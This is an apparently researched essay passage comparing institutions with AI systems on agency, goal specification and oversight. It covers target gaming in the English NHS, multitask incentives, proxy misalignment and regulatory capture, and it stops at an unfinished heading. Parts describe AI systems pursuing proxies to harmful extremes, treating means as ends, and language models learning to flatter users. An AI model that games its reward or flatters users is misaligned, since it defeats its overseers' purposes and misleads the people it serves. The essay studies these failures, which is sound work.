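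Kulveit compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when insights about strategy were scattered among books on war, gambling and board games. Ordinary game theory does not provide a test for whether several players form a larger one, because it usually treats the players as given.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has outlined a theory called "coalitional agency", in which every agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. Ngo hopes to show how a coalition could have goals, whereas Cyert and March, whose coalition view is easily confused with his, denied that a coalition has any.

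Ngo objects to Harsanyi's weighted sum because it gives members a reason to lie. If a group's decisions depend on how much each member says they want something, everyone will exaggerate. Members may also break the agreement once they see it has gone against them. Ngo therefore thinks members should look for "incentive-compatible" procedures, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. For example, two people can share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. Since members cannot foresee every decision they will face, they should bargain over procedures rather than outcomes.

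In Ngo's sketch, a group would form its beliefs through a prediction market, in which members bet on what will happen. It would choose plans by auction and settle its values by vote. The market prices would serve as the group's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals, so a large coalition could meet List's conditions for agency. Some might object that members who could all do better by merging into a single utility maximiser would do so. Ngo replies that this ignores lying, broken promises and interference from outsiders, which any real coalition has to deal with. Ngo calls the work tentative, and nobody has yet shown that bargaining would lead to these procedures.

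### When every member gains from being part of a group

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove a set of theorems about one part of this programme in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each agent by a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. Each probability represents both how strongly the agent expects that outcome and how strongly it favours it. They measure an agent's satisfaction with an outcome by the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it. This measure comes from machine learning, where developers train language models to give a high log-probability to their training text.

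A group's probabilities are then a combination, or "pool", of its members' probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the products so they add up to 1. Either way, the group is the same kind of object as its members, as Kulveit requires. A member gains from joining if its average satisfaction is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

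Suppose two directors of a company both strongly favour plan C but have different second choices. The table shows their probabilities and the results of pooling them with equal weights.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Each director's average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 alone | 9% | 1% | 90% | −0.36 |
| Director 2 alone | 1% | 9% | 90% | −0.36 |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.45 |
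| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | −0.32 |

Averaging leaves the chance of plan C unchanged and makes each director's least favourite plan more likely, so both directors lose. Multiplying lowers the chance of any plan that either director dislikes, which raises the chance of plan C, and both gain.

Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. They compare it to a random dictatorship, in which the group draws lots and does whatever the winner wants. Logarithmic pooling can make every member strictly better off, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the group's probability always lies between those of its members. If one director assigns a merger a probability of 80% and another assigns it 60%, the group might settle on about 70%, which leaves the first director worse off. If the directors favour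 opposite outcomes, the compromise leaves both worse off.

Some agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights will benefit them all. Benefits also need not pass down the hierarchy. A department may gain from joining a company while one of its teams loses, even though the team's views count towards the department's. So a theory that treats every level alike still needs a criterion for whose gains matter.

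These theorems are about neural networks and apply to institutions only by analogy. The greatest obstacle to applying them is that the framework uses a single number for both what an agent expects and what it wants. A company may think bankruptcy very likely but want to avoid it. List's definition separates beliefs from goals, which is necessary for describing most institutions.

### A test based on behaviour

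Another approach starts from what the group does, without assuming that its members benefit. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as an agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as rational and goal-directed. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but they make it precise by comparing two models of the same situation. They are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might form a larger agent with goals that none of them has, but the test applies to groups of people too.

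The low-level model describes the individuals. It lists the relevant variables, such as each citizen's vote, and how they affect one another. It also describes how each person's way of deciding would change if, for example, a tax or another person's strategy changed. The high-level model does the same for groups, so a country might appear as a single decision-maker.

A mapping between the two models translates both facts and changes. For example, it might translate 200 votes into one national policy, and a tax on certain citizens into a change in what the country wants. The high-level model is valid if two methods give the same prediction for every change the mapping covers. An observer can work out what the individuals will do after the change and then translate the result, or translate the change first and then work out what the country will do. If the model is valid, the observer can ignore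 the individuals when predicting the effects of these changes on the country.

An agent in this framework is a decision-maker that always responds to its circumstances in the way that best serves some utility function. This definition alone would include everything, even a rock, because any behavior is optimal under a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose way of deciding differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes Dennett's lectern, which would stay where it is whatever happened around it.

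They then prove (Proposition 16) that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the individuals behind its decision all follow rules that never change, whatever happens elsewhere; the high-level model keeps all the information the decision depends on; and every change in the high-level model corresponds to some change among the individuals. Imagine a benefits office in which each clerk applies a fixed manual. The clerks treat different applicants differently, but the manual stays the same even if it has stopped helping anyone. Redescribing this office at a higher level, under these conditions, will not make it an agent that adapts in pursuit of a goal. If a manager rewrites the manual when results are poor, the proposition no longer applies, although this alone does not show that the office is an agent.

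A group can pass the test even if none of its members shares its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues show this for a common type of learning program with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor's only goal is to get high ratings from the critic, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately, yet together they behave like a single agent that seeks reward. A sales team would work the same way if the salespeople cared only about their appraisals and the appraiser cared only about judging sales correctly.

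A shared goal, however, is not enough to make two agents count as one. Suppose two colleagues both want their project to succeed, and each has to choose between an old method and a new one. The project earns 1 if they both use the old method, 2 if they both use the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are using the old method, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent controlling both choices would pick the new method. Whether the pair counts as one agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

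### From two countries to a simulated world

The paper applies the test to countries that choose how much to pollute. Each country benefits from the production that causes its pollution but suffers from the world total. If a country's pollution is *q* and the world total is *Q*, its utility is *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². *A* measures the benefit of production, *B* how quickly that benefit diminishes, and *D* the harm from the total. A country that takes the others' pollution as given does best by choosing *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

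Suppose two countries each have *A* = 4, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.5. Each then chooses *q* = 2 − 0.5*Q*. Adding the two equations gives *Q* = 4 − *Q*, so the total is 2 and each country pollutes 1.

Now suppose a campaign in one country reduces its *A* to 2. Its best choice becomes 1 − 0.5*Q*, the total falls to 1.5, and its own pollution falls to 0.25. The other country's pollution rises to 1.25, although its preferences have not changed, because a little more pollution does less harm when the total is lower. Someone who assumed the other country's pollution was fixed would have expected the total to fall further, to about 1.33.

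In this example the countries are agents by assumption. Jørgensen and colleagues wanted to know whether the same formulas would still work if citizens made the decisions by voting. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, each with slightly different values of *A*, *B* and *D*. They then reduced many citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute under three voting rules:

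- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting.** Citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes honesty their best policy. The country chooses the level of pollution with the greatest total benefit to its citizens.
- **Median voting.** Each citizen votes for a level, and the middle vote wins.
- **Random dictator.** The country picks a citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

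The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's preferences. They tested the resulting predictions on 500 new sets and compared them with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay at its original level. The errors in the table are averages over the tests, added up across the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
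|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is the least surprising. When a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, that sum has exactly the same form as the formula for a country's utility, so the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The median result is more informative, because there was no guarantee that any national utility function would fit.

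Under a random dictator, a different person's preferences may decide each time, so the country has no stable preferences to discover. But any model not given the dictator's identity will predict badly, so the result does not show whether the country has no goal or is merely hard to predict.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. The simulation cannot show that real countries are agents, because it leaves out the ministries, parties and lobbies that make their agency doubtful. It also avoids the difficulty behind List and Pettit's theorem, because the citizens vote on a single number and can be ranked by how much pollution they want.

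The baseline is also easy to beat, since it assumes that nothing changes. A tougher baseline would be an equally large neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents. If it did just as well, the assumption of agency would not have made the predictions more accurate, although it might still make them easier to understand.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

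To apply the causal test, an observer has to choose which variables to include and which individuals to group together. Grouping people into five countries gives one set of possible agents, and grouping them into political parties that span several countries would give another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether any system counts as an agent depends on the chosen frame of reference, much as a train's speed depends on what it is measured against.

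They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that each depends on a choice:

- **It has a boundary.** A person holding a stick might include it or not. Similarly, a company might or might not include its subsidiaries and contractors.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not. But whether a causal model identifies something as an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes. A small state that votes as its powerful neighbour wishes may look like the source of its vote until someone adds the neighbour to the model.
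- **It has a goal.** Some goal fits any behaviour, so the observer needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees.
- **It adapts.** The observer has to decide which changes count. A firm that raises its prices by a fixed formula whenever costs rise is adapting if any change in price counts, but not if only a change in the formula does.

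David Abel and co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples require. A company's boundary can be drawn in different places, but some boundaries are much more useful than others. If it were drawn around everyone in the company whose surname begins with M, nobody could predict the group's behaviour by assigning it a goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be used to choose between frames, which brings their position close to Dennett's.

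More than one frame can predict well. In the simulation with median voting, a model of 1,000 citizens and a model of five countries make nearly the same predictions about pollution. Someone who wants to know how the other countries would respond if one introduced a new tax can use the simpler five-country model. They would need the model of citizens to find out which citizens would have to change their minds before the country changed its policy.

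## Specifying what an institution should pursue

Whether or not a health service has goals of its own, someone has to decide what it should do and then put that decision into words or numbers. Either step can go wrong. A government may choose an aim that suits ministers better than patients, or it may choose a good aim but set a target that hospitals can meet without achieving that aim. AI developers take the same two steps when they decide whom a system should serve and turn that decision into something they can train the system on.

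### Whose goals count

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals a system should pursue. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a program that recommends posts on a social network and sets it to maximise user engagement. The program makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the program too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on anyway, the program is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. Better engineering could help in the first case, but in the second Mark will change course only if laws, norms or markets give him a reason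 to.

The distinction applies to institutions with little adjustment. A tobacco company that reduced what Jensen and Meckling called agency costs would be more directly aligned with its shareholders and better at selling cigarettes.

Social alignment also requires some account of what society wants. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can always turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and making nobody a dictator. Under majority voting, for example, a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding up people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, avoids Arrow's result but encourages the exaggeration that worried Ngo.

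Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit respond with a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it never goes against rankings that members of a society generally agree on. Nearly all of them may agree, for example, that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about how B and C compare. Korinek and Balwit see human rights as a way of recording such partial agreement, since rights rule some things out and leave the rest open. Their standard is a sensible minimum, but it gives no guidance on many of the choices that institutions exist to make, such as how to divide a health budget between cancer and mental illness. It also gives less guidance as the group gets larger, because larger groups agree on less.

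In practice, a delegate often has several principals who have never combined their wishes. An American federal agency answers to both Congress and the president. When they want opposite things, the agency can side with whichever it prefers, and neither has much control over it. Each principal may also lobby the delegate for its own purposes and leave the others to check what the delegate does. An AI system can be in a similar position if one company develops it, a shop uses it to advise customers, and a customer asks it whether the more expensive product is worth the money. The developer can at least decide in advance whose instructions take priority, which is harder to arrange between two branches of government.

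### Contracts with gaps

Even if the principals agree on what they want, they still have to tell the delegate. A complete contract would specify what the delegate should do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to the language models behind chatbots and argues that perfect alignment would in theory require such a contract. But real contracts always have gaps, because drafters make mistakes and fail to foresee things, long contracts are expensive to write, and a term is of little use if no court can tell whether someone has broken it.

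The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2018 that an AI system's reward function is an incomplete contract too. A reward function is a rule that scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers leave things out for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts. They make errors, some of what they value is hard to measure, and every addition takes work.

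Imagine a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, with a vase in the way. If the reward function does not mention the vase, the robot loses nothing by knocking it over. A removal worker's contract probably doesn't mention vases either, but the worker knows that the customer would mind and that the firm might have to pay for the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argued that human contracts work despite their gaps because culture and law supply unwritten terms. They proposed research into AI systems that could fill gaps in the same way.

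Economists usually take the delegate's goals as given and ask what incentives would make a worker who would rather be at home do a good job, whereas AI developers try to set the delegate's goals. Korinek and Balwit think this difference is smaller than it looks, because military leaders and managers also try to change what their subordinates care about, and programmers often have to work around software whose basic design they cannot alter.

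### When a bonus makes things worse

A principal may know exactly what work a contract leaves out and still be unable to include it, because nobody can measure it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when such work competes for the delegate's time with work that is easy to measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

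A simple version of the model shows how this works. Let *m* be the effort a teacher puts into skills that the school can measure, and *u* the effort put into those it cannot. Assume that:

- The value to the school is min(*m*, *u*), the smaller of the two, so neither kind of teaching is worth anything without the other.
- The personal cost to the teacher is (*m* + *u* − 2)²/2. The teacher is happiest doing two units of work in total and does not mind how they are divided.

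If the school pays a flat salary, the teacher does two units of work and divides them as the school asks. The school asks for one unit of each kind, so *m* = *u* = 1 and the value is 1.

Now the school adds a bonus of 1 for each unit of *m*. The teacher works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals the bonus it earns, which happens when *m* + *u* − 2 = 1, or three units in total. Only effort on *m* earns the bonus, so the teacher sets *m* = 3 and *u* = 0. The teacher is working 50% harder and measured performance has tripled, but the value to the school is zero.

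In this version of the model, a bonus of 0.01 would do the same damage, because a teacher who is indifferent between the tasks will switch for any gain. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom proved a more general result for a building contractor whose work is worthless without some unmeasurable quality, such as attention to detail. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share of measured performance, the best one sets that share at zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. They thought this helped explain why employers use bonuses much less than simpler economic theories predict.

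The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, a bonus for test scores could improve both. The result also depends on the delegate being willing to do some work without a bonus. Where tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest having one person do the measurable work under strong incentives and another do the rest for a salary.

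A developer who trains an AI system only by reward has no equivalent of the flat salary, because a system that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing. The developer can weaken the pressure, for instance by stopping the training early, but the training still needs a score, and that score will leave out whatever the developer cannot measure.

### What happens when a system pursues a proxy to the limit

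In the school example, the school would get some value if it could measure everything that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how much harm a proxy can do if it leaves out even one thing the principal cares about. In their model, the principal cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so gains in one feature eventually require losses in another. The principal gives the system a proxy that includes only some features, and the system keeps raising its score on the proxy for as long as it can.

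Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that the principal's utility will eventually fall below any given level, however low, under two conditions:

- **Extremes are impossible or bad.** If the system changes the world enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse for the principal than any level we choose. Mathematically, the set of feasible states that give the principal at least a given utility is always compact, meaning closed and bounded.
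- **A neglected feature can fall far enough.** At least one feature that the proxy leaves out has a sufficiently low minimum.

The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of four scores, one for each of these goals. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100.

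Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and the other two scores at 7 each, for a total of 16, and the designers tell the system to maximise only the first two. If it shifts attention evenly towards these, the total rises at first, so early results would make the proxy look good. The total peaks at 20, when every score is 5. But the proxy can still improve, so the system continues until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

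The loss stops there because no score in this version can fall below zero. The theorem's condition on neglected features concerns this lower limit. If the system could keep gaining revenue by reducing well-being indefinitely, the total could fall without limit.

The theorem also assumes that the system pursues its proxy to the limit, which few organisations do. Simon's firms stop searching once they find an acceptable option, and the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied used a crude pricing program for decades. A wrong target does less damage when an institution pursues it only partway. The same specification error is therefore likely to be more dangerous in a very capable AI system than in an ordinary bureaucracy.

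Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system could leave every feature the proxy omits unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But nobody has written down the long list of things it would have to avoid affecting. Alternatively, the principal could keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the features that currently matter most. They prove that this improves matters, up to a point, if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and does not stop them from changing the proxy. Governments revise targets for public services in a similar way. They have more trouble with companies, which can change their products much faster than a legislature can change the law.

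A proxy that includes the true goal can still fail if it also gives credit for the means of reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple artificial environment. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If it stays at an intermediate step instead, it earns an average of one-twentieth of the large reward per period. This earns more over time, so a system that maximises its average reward never goes on to the final goal. A charity could make the same mistake if it gave staff a little credit for every pound they raised, and helping people kept them away from donors for months.

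### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 the Department of Health gave National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England an annual star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score. A few key targets mattered most. Managers of organisations that did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this "targets and terror" and compared its reported successes with evidence of gaming, meaning that organisations met a target while defeating its purpose, or let performance slip where no target applied.

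The reported improvements were large:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April–June 2004) |
| Life-threatening calls that the slowest ambulance services reached within eight minutes | about 40% (1999–2000) | nearly 70% (2002–03) |

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only after the target became a key part of the star ratings. The rest of the United Kingdom had no star ratings, so it provided a comparison. In March 2003, almost no patients on waiting lists in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

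Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood also found many ways in which organisations had met targets without providing the service the targets stood for. An official study found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The records of such services showed a sharp spike in the number of responses at eight minutes, when it should have been declining gradually. Some services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which helped them reach the 75% target but left rural patients waiting longer.

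Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring A&E waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. A hospital could meet a separate target for giving emergency patients a bed by putting its trolleys in a hallway and calling them beds.

The most serious case closely resembles the multitask model. A major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, though the true number is probably higher.

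Nobody systematically audited the figures, so it is hard to establish how much of the reported improvement was real. Bevan and Hood concluded that they could not tell. LSE, the university where Bevan worked, quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins as saying he had "no doubt" that the approach worked, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times, which fell sharply.

Bevan and Hood's evidence suggests that much, but not all, of the officially reported fall in waiting times was genuine. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations found errors in at least one indicator at 19, but deliberate misreporting at only three. In patient surveys, the share who said A&E had dealt with them within four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%.

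The health service therefore did better than the school in the simple model, where the bonus destroyed all the value. Quick treatment is worth something even when follow-up care suffers. But the ratings were a poor guide to the overall quality of care. A separate study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and its results in adult intensive care.

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, because the alternatives had problems of their own. They proposed making it harder to predict what inspectors would measure and when, auditing the data properly, and sending people to visit. It is easier to game a published formula than to prepare for an inspector who might ask about anything.

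### Losing a value one level at a time

A target can also go wrong as it passes through several institutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens on social media. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system records this as engagement, such as clicks and time spent. The company counts daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a fair guide to the one before it, but a user who scrolls alone until two in the morning improves all of them without getting the connection they wanted.

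Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and their co-authors conclude that aligning AI systems with the organisations that operate them is not enough, because those organisations may have the wrong goals. "Full-stack alignment" means aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value at the same time. This is close to Korinek and Balwit's social alignment, but Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and their co-authors put much of the blame on the way people represent values, and they criticise two common methods of doing so.

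Economists and many AI researchers usually specify goals by recording people's preferences, often by observing what they choose. A list of choices does not show whether someone scrolls because they enjoy it, because they are addicted or because their friends expect a reply. It also leaves out the reasons people would give for their preferences. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings look like a difference in taste, even though each group has arguments that the other could answer.

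The newer method is to write values as text, as companies do in mission statements and AI developers do in lists of principles for their models. Suppose a developer instructs a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help the student learn, and explaining the ideas might do a bit of both. The word "helpful" does not determine which response is right, so the model may respond differently to similar requests.

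Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", structured representations that restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate, without dictating which values people should hold. One version excludes anything people want only as a means to something else, so "acquiring wealth" would not count. Another counts a change in values as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in the old ones.

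The most developed example is a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation. It works in three steps:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might end up caring that the girl can talk to mentors with more experience of life.
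2. Participants compare pairs of these values and judge whether a person who moved from one to the other would become wiser.
3. An algorithm combines the comparisons into a network and identifies the values that participants collectively consider wisest in that situation.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people on opposite sides of an argument can accept the same process. It does not show that an institution would behave better if it used the results, and the process does not include applying the winning values to a model's responses.

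The proposal for institutions is more speculative. Large groups of consumers would hire AI-based intermediaries to negotiate with companies and pay each company according to how much it contributed to its customers' flourishing. A gym would earn money when its members stayed healthy and energetic, not simply for signing them up. But the intermediaries would need a measure of flourishing, and companies would then have a reason to improve the measure by whatever means were cheapest. Edelman and colleagues list how to measure such benefits without inviting manipulation as an open question. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations so far.

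A better description of what users value would also leave part of the problem unsolved. The managers of a social network may already know that many users would rather see their friends than scroll, but if advertisers pay for each advertisement users see, the company still earns more when they scroll. Thick models could help a company that wants to serve its users and has misunderstood them, but a company that knows what its users value and profits from ignoring it needs different incentives.

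### How people fill the gaps, and how far AI models can

Institutions and AI systems both have principals who cannot write down everything they want, and both can do harm by pursuing a measurable substitute. The parallel is weaker in situations that the instructions do not cover. When a shop in England sells a kettle, the law adds a promise that it is of satisfactory quality, even if the customer never asked for one. If the shop and the customer disagree about what "satisfactory" means, a court can decide, and its decision may guide later cases.

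Professional norms fill gaps that would never come before a court. In 2000 St George's, an NHS organisation in London, twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Bevan and Hood note that such failures would not have affected a hospital's star rating. The doctors and managers evidently cared about something the targets did not reward.

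The multitask model gives a different result if the teacher also gets 2 units of personal satisfaction from each unit of value to the school. With a flat salary, the teacher now chooses *m* = *u* = 1.5. A bonus of 1 for each unit of *m* raises both to 1.75, because a teacher who neglected *u* would lose more satisfaction than they gained in bonuses. The bonus therefore makes a committed teacher slightly more useful, although it reduced an indifferent teacher's value to zero. If the teacher got less than 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit of value, however, they would again put everything into *m*. Strong incentives can therefore overwhelm a moderate commitment to the job. Bevan and Hood feared that honest managers would learn to game the targets once they saw what they lost by being honest.

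AI systems used to lack even the understanding that such commitment requires. In 2022, Korinek and Balwit expected that AI systems would probably be unable to use common sense to resolve ambiguous instructions. They imagined a user who tells his phone assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, and the assistant wakes his boss instead. Current language models handle such ambiguity well. A model that knows the time and can see the contact list would probably choose the brother or ask. Developers now rely on this ability when they give models written principles to interpret, much as a legislature relies on judges to decide what "reasonable care" requires.

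This removes much of the difference that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described in 2018, since a current model also knows that people mind broken vases. Edelman and colleagues are right that a word like "helpful" does not determine an answer, but the same is true of "reasonable". Courts apply such words with some consistency because they follow precedents, give reasons and let the losing side appeal. A developer can imitate part of this by collecting judgements on difficult cases and training the model to follow them. But the developer writes the rules, interprets them and has a commercial interest in the outcome. A customer who thinks the model has misread a principle usually has no independent body to appeal to.

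An agent may also understand the purpose of an instruction and not act on it. The ambulance managers knew that the eight-minute target was meant to save lives, but some changed the records. Language models can have a similar fault when developers train them on people's approval, which is a proxy for good answers. Such a model may learn to flatter users even though it can correctly explain why an honest answer would serve them better.

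## Overseeing, correcting and closing institutions

The English ambulance services that altered their recorded response times got away with it partly because nobody systematically checked the figures. Officials in London could not observe every ambulance call, and the people who knew the true times had their jobs at stake. The sociologist Max Weber thought politicians face this problem whenever they hand work to experts, because officials protect their position by keeping what they know secret. Some later scholars concluded that delegating a task means giving up control of it.

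Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, think this goes too far. A legislature that can still reward and punish officials loses control only if it cannot tell whether a decision deserves reward or punishment. To find out, it can investigate for itself, ask the officials, or listen to informed outsiders. But investigating takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save, the officials may not want to tell, and outsiders may have reasons to mislead.

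### Patrols and alarms

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave the two main designs for oversight their usual names in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police-patrol" oversight, the overseer checks a sample of the delegate's work for faults. In "fire-alarm" oversight, the overseer gives affected people a way to complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress sensibly leaves most of the watching to people who have their own reasons to watch. They were replying to critics who had accused Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise the executive.

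Patrols need an inspector who can recognise a fault on sight. They work best when faults are common, or when the delegate cannot predict where the inspector will look. If one file in 200 contains a serious error, an inspector who reads 50 files at random has only a 22% chance of finding one. Alarms take less work for the overseer and direct attention to actual harm, but they depend on the victims knowing what happened. Patients know when a hospital cancels their operation, but a rural patient may never learn that the ambulance took so long because its depot had moved to town.

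The overseer also has to decide which complaints to believe. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins modelled a legislature that must accept or reject an official's proposal after hearing from an informant who may be lying. Four things help the legislature to learn from what it hears:

- **A penalty for lying.** The informant loses something if the legislature discovers a lie.
- **A costly action.** An official who spends two years pushing a proposal through probably expects it to change a good deal, though this does not reveal whether the change is for the better.
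- **Shared aims.** An informant who wants the same outcome as the legislature has little reason to mislead it.
- **A chance of verification.** Someone else may reveal the truth before the legislature decides.

If all four are missing, the legislature can learn nothing from the informant. Even an uncertain penalty can help. Suppose a trade association that lies about a proposed rule has a 20% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost it $50 million in fines and lost influence, so its expected penalty for lying is $10 million. If it says the rule is good for the public, the legislature can infer that the association is either telling the truth or stands to gain more than $10 million by lying.

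Often the easiest way to check an informant's claims is to hear from its opponents. If a chemical company and an environmental charity both comment on the same rule, each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. This works best on issues where several well-informed groups disagree.

Oversight seems to change what officials do. For *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2017) collected 14,431 reported failings of US government agencies from inspectors' reports, auditors' lists and newspaper editorials. Failings that Congress held a hearing on were 18.5% less likely to come up again the next year than similar failings without a hearing. In one case, the federal road-safety agency had been slow to build a database that Congress ordered after faulty Firestone tyres were linked to more than 100 deaths. It completed the first phase nine months after a hostile hearing. The 18.5%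 figure may be somewhat too high, because auditors and editors might assume a hearing had dealt with a problem and stop writing about it.

Brian Feinstein also found that congressional committees sometimes prefer not to investigate an agency. A committee can hold a hearing, but only Congress as a whole can change the law. A committee that likes what an agency is doing may therefore stay quiet about the agency's failings, for fear of prompting a law the committee would dislike.

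### How a regulator comes to serve the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this was the normal result of regulation. The process does not require bribery:

1. A regulator has powers that companies value, such as the power to keep new competitors out.
2. A few companies share the gains, while the costs fall on many people. If a rule adds $5 a year to the fares of 20 million travellers, ten airlines gain $10 million each, but no traveller loses enough to hire a lawyer.
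3. The airlines therefore follow the regulator's work closely, supply much of its information and support helpful politicians. Few travellers do any of this.
4. Officials who please the airlines have a quiet life and may get a job offer later. Those who annoy them face lawsuits and complaints from legislators.
5. The rules gradually move towards what the airlines want.

Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to set higher weight limits for lorries where farmers owned more of them and where lorries were less of a competitive threat to the railways.

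Regulatory capture is especially damaging when oversight relies on complaints. The groups best able to complain are content, and the people who are losing out may not know it, so an overseer who receives no complaints cannot tell whether a regulator is captured or doing its job well.

Later evidence on capture is mixed. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more strictly, perhaps to show their skill. Stigler's theory also does not easily explain why Congress opened the airline industry to competition in 1978, although most large airlines objected. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed in 1985.

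### Who guards the guardians

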